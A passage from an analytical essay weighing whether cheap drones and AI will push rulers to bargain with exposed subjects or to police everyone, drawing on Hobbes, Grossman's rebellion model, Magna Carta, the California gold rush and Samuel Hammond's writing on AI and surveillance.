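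The paper is about AI in government rather than drones, and it doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is. Its framework helps explain why the distribution and concentration theses can both be true of the same country. A government that fears an absent Leviathan can use that fear to justify building a despotic one. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, human oversight of official decisions, and new ways for citizens to take part in government, to strengthen the state without weakening the public.

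The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, made a bleaker forecast in the essay *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019). Torres took the word "omniviolence" from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. It refers to a world in which very few people can kill very many, through engineered diseases as well as swarms of drones. Hobbes held that people obey states in return for protection, which states in such a world would be unable to provide.

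Today's drones fall far short of this. In Kherson, fewer than one strike in 100 seems to cause a verified civilian casualty. At that rate, a group would need more than 100,000 attacks to hurt 1,000 people. A surprise attack would probably hurt more people per strike, and autonomy could allow many more launches at once. But for now Torres's argument applies much better to diseases than to drones, because diseases spread by themselves, while someone has to build each drone.

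### The case that exposed rulers will bargain

The hopeful view has some theoretical support. Caruso summarises a 1991 model by the economist Herschel Grossman in which a ruler taxes peasant families, who divide their time between farming, serving as the ruler's soldiers and rebelling. Higher taxes discourage farming and make rebellion more attractive. If insurrection has a real chance of success, the ruler does best by hiring soldiers and also setting taxes low enough to deter rebellion completely. The peasants gain from being able to rebel, even though none of them does.

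This is the strongest version of the fifth step of the distribution thesis. It also explains why evidence for the step might be hard to find, because if a ruler cuts taxes to avoid an uprising, there is no attack to record and he has no reason to admit that he was afraid.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) gives the example of England's King John, who taxed his barons heavily to pay his war debts and confiscated the Church's lands. In 1215 some 2,000 earls, barons and knights marched on London and forced him to accept Magna Carta. It required a council of nobles to consent to new taxes and forbade the king to seize property without due process.

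The barons had several advantages that a drone pilot lacks. King John knew who they were, and they acted together. They held land and commanded men, so they could promise to stop fighting and keep that promise. Even so, John had the Pope annul Magna Carta within about ten weeks, and civil war followed. The charter lasted as law because governments reissued it after his death.

Weaker parties can also routinely restrain the strong. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses *reverse dominance hierarchies*, in which the members of a group combine to stop any one of them from dominating the rest. It likens these coalitions to Hobbes's Leviathan and uses them to suggest how AI systems might keep one another in check. Among humans, such coalitions need weapons that let several ordinary people overcome one strong person, and a cheap drone is such a weapon. But drones alone are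 not enough, because the members must also agree on who is behaving badly and trust one another to act.

Boyce and Bruner studied how hard this kind of agreement is to reach. In their model, people who rely on their own guns contribute nothing to protecting one another's property. A king who taxes everyone can end the conflict completely, but he may keep all the gains. People can do without him if they first commit some resources to common protection and only then decide how much to spend on production and guns. This works when production is valuable enough, and it gets harder as the population grows, because more people leave protection to others.

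They use the California gold rush to illustrate the problem. By the end of 1848 there were between 5,000 and 10,000 miners, who settled the size of claims at meetings, usually by majority vote, and helped one another keep claim jumpers away. Another 40,000 people arrived in 1849. Protecting a claim became harder and harder, and the miners' system collapsed. If drones raise the number of people who can threaten their neighbours, agreements of this sort will be harder to keep and a king will look more attractive, as Hobbes would have predicted.

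Bargains can fail even when both sides would gain from them. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government that offers a rival group a payment to avoid conflict when nobody is sure how strong each side is, and examines when some payment would guarantee peace. Drones add to this uncertainty because a few workshops can change a group's strength within months, and outsiders can't easily count its drones. Preferences can also prevent a bargain. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) finds that when evolution shapes the preferences of a small set of rivals, they reject peaceful divisions and choose violence more often than purely self-interested players would.

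### The reply that rulers will police everyone

Grossman's ruler uses both soldiers and lower taxes, and how much he relies on each depends partly on what it costs him. If the loyal machines in Forethought's argument do the soldiering, force gets cheaper. If they also do the farming, he no longer loses revenue when high taxes discourage peasants from working. He then has less reason to concede anything, even if some of his subjects could kill him.

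A second objection is that a ruler who makes concessions can satisfy most of his opponents but rarely all of them. If 1,000 people are able and willing to attack him and a reform satisfies 900, he still faces the other 100, who may be the most extreme or may want something no reform could provide. He could, at least in principle, put all 1,000 under surveillance.

Samuel Hammond makes a similar point in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He imagines that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. People could get used to having no privacy or line their walls with something the glasses can't see through, or the state could inspect everyone's glasses. An agreement not to use the glasses wouldn't hold, because each person would gain by cheating.

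Hammond thinks few people will misuse AI in dangerous ways, but that those few could lead to restrictions on everyone else. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. The 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001 changed how everybody travels by air. Hammond considers the response an overreaction, and notes that fear of flying plausibly caused about 1,600 additional road deaths in the following year. The security rules remained after that fear faded. If AI makes parks and shops as hard to protect as airports, he expects airport-like restrictions in more of ordinary life.

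Hammond favours developing defences quickly, so that people can protect themselves without a police state. This aim is sensible, but defences against drones still work much better for particular buildings than for whole cities.

In democracies, private bodies might do the surveillance instead of the state. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II*, Hammond argues that Western countries are unlikely to adopt China's strict controls on AI, but already leave a lot of surveillance to employers, credit agencies, data brokers and other private bodies. A shop that requires face recognition at the door because it fears drones or bombs would be using a power that many constitutions deny to the police.

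Rulers may also have a reason not to remove the danger entirely. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022) points out that Hobbes's state offers protection in exchange for obedience, so it benefits when its citizens fear what would happen without it. A government could therefore exaggerate the threat from drones, or keep its emergency powers long after the threat has passed. It can easily exploit a real attack too, as Maduro's government did when it arrested opposition politicians after the Caracas attack.

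Policing everyone has limits. Police can't easily find a 3D printer making drone parts in an ordinary house, and drones could attack the data centres that AI surveillance depends on.

Surveillance can also provoke the attacks it is supposed to prevent. In the first-strike game, a dissident who would rather live quietly has a reason to attack once he thinks the state is likely enough to come for him. Mass arrests make that seem more likely. If he has a cheap and anonymous weapon, he may have reason to attack even when he puts the chance at only one in six. A ruler could avoid this by watching people closely and arresting only those preparing an attack, but innocent people would have to believe he was doing so, and a secret police force has trouble convincing people of that.
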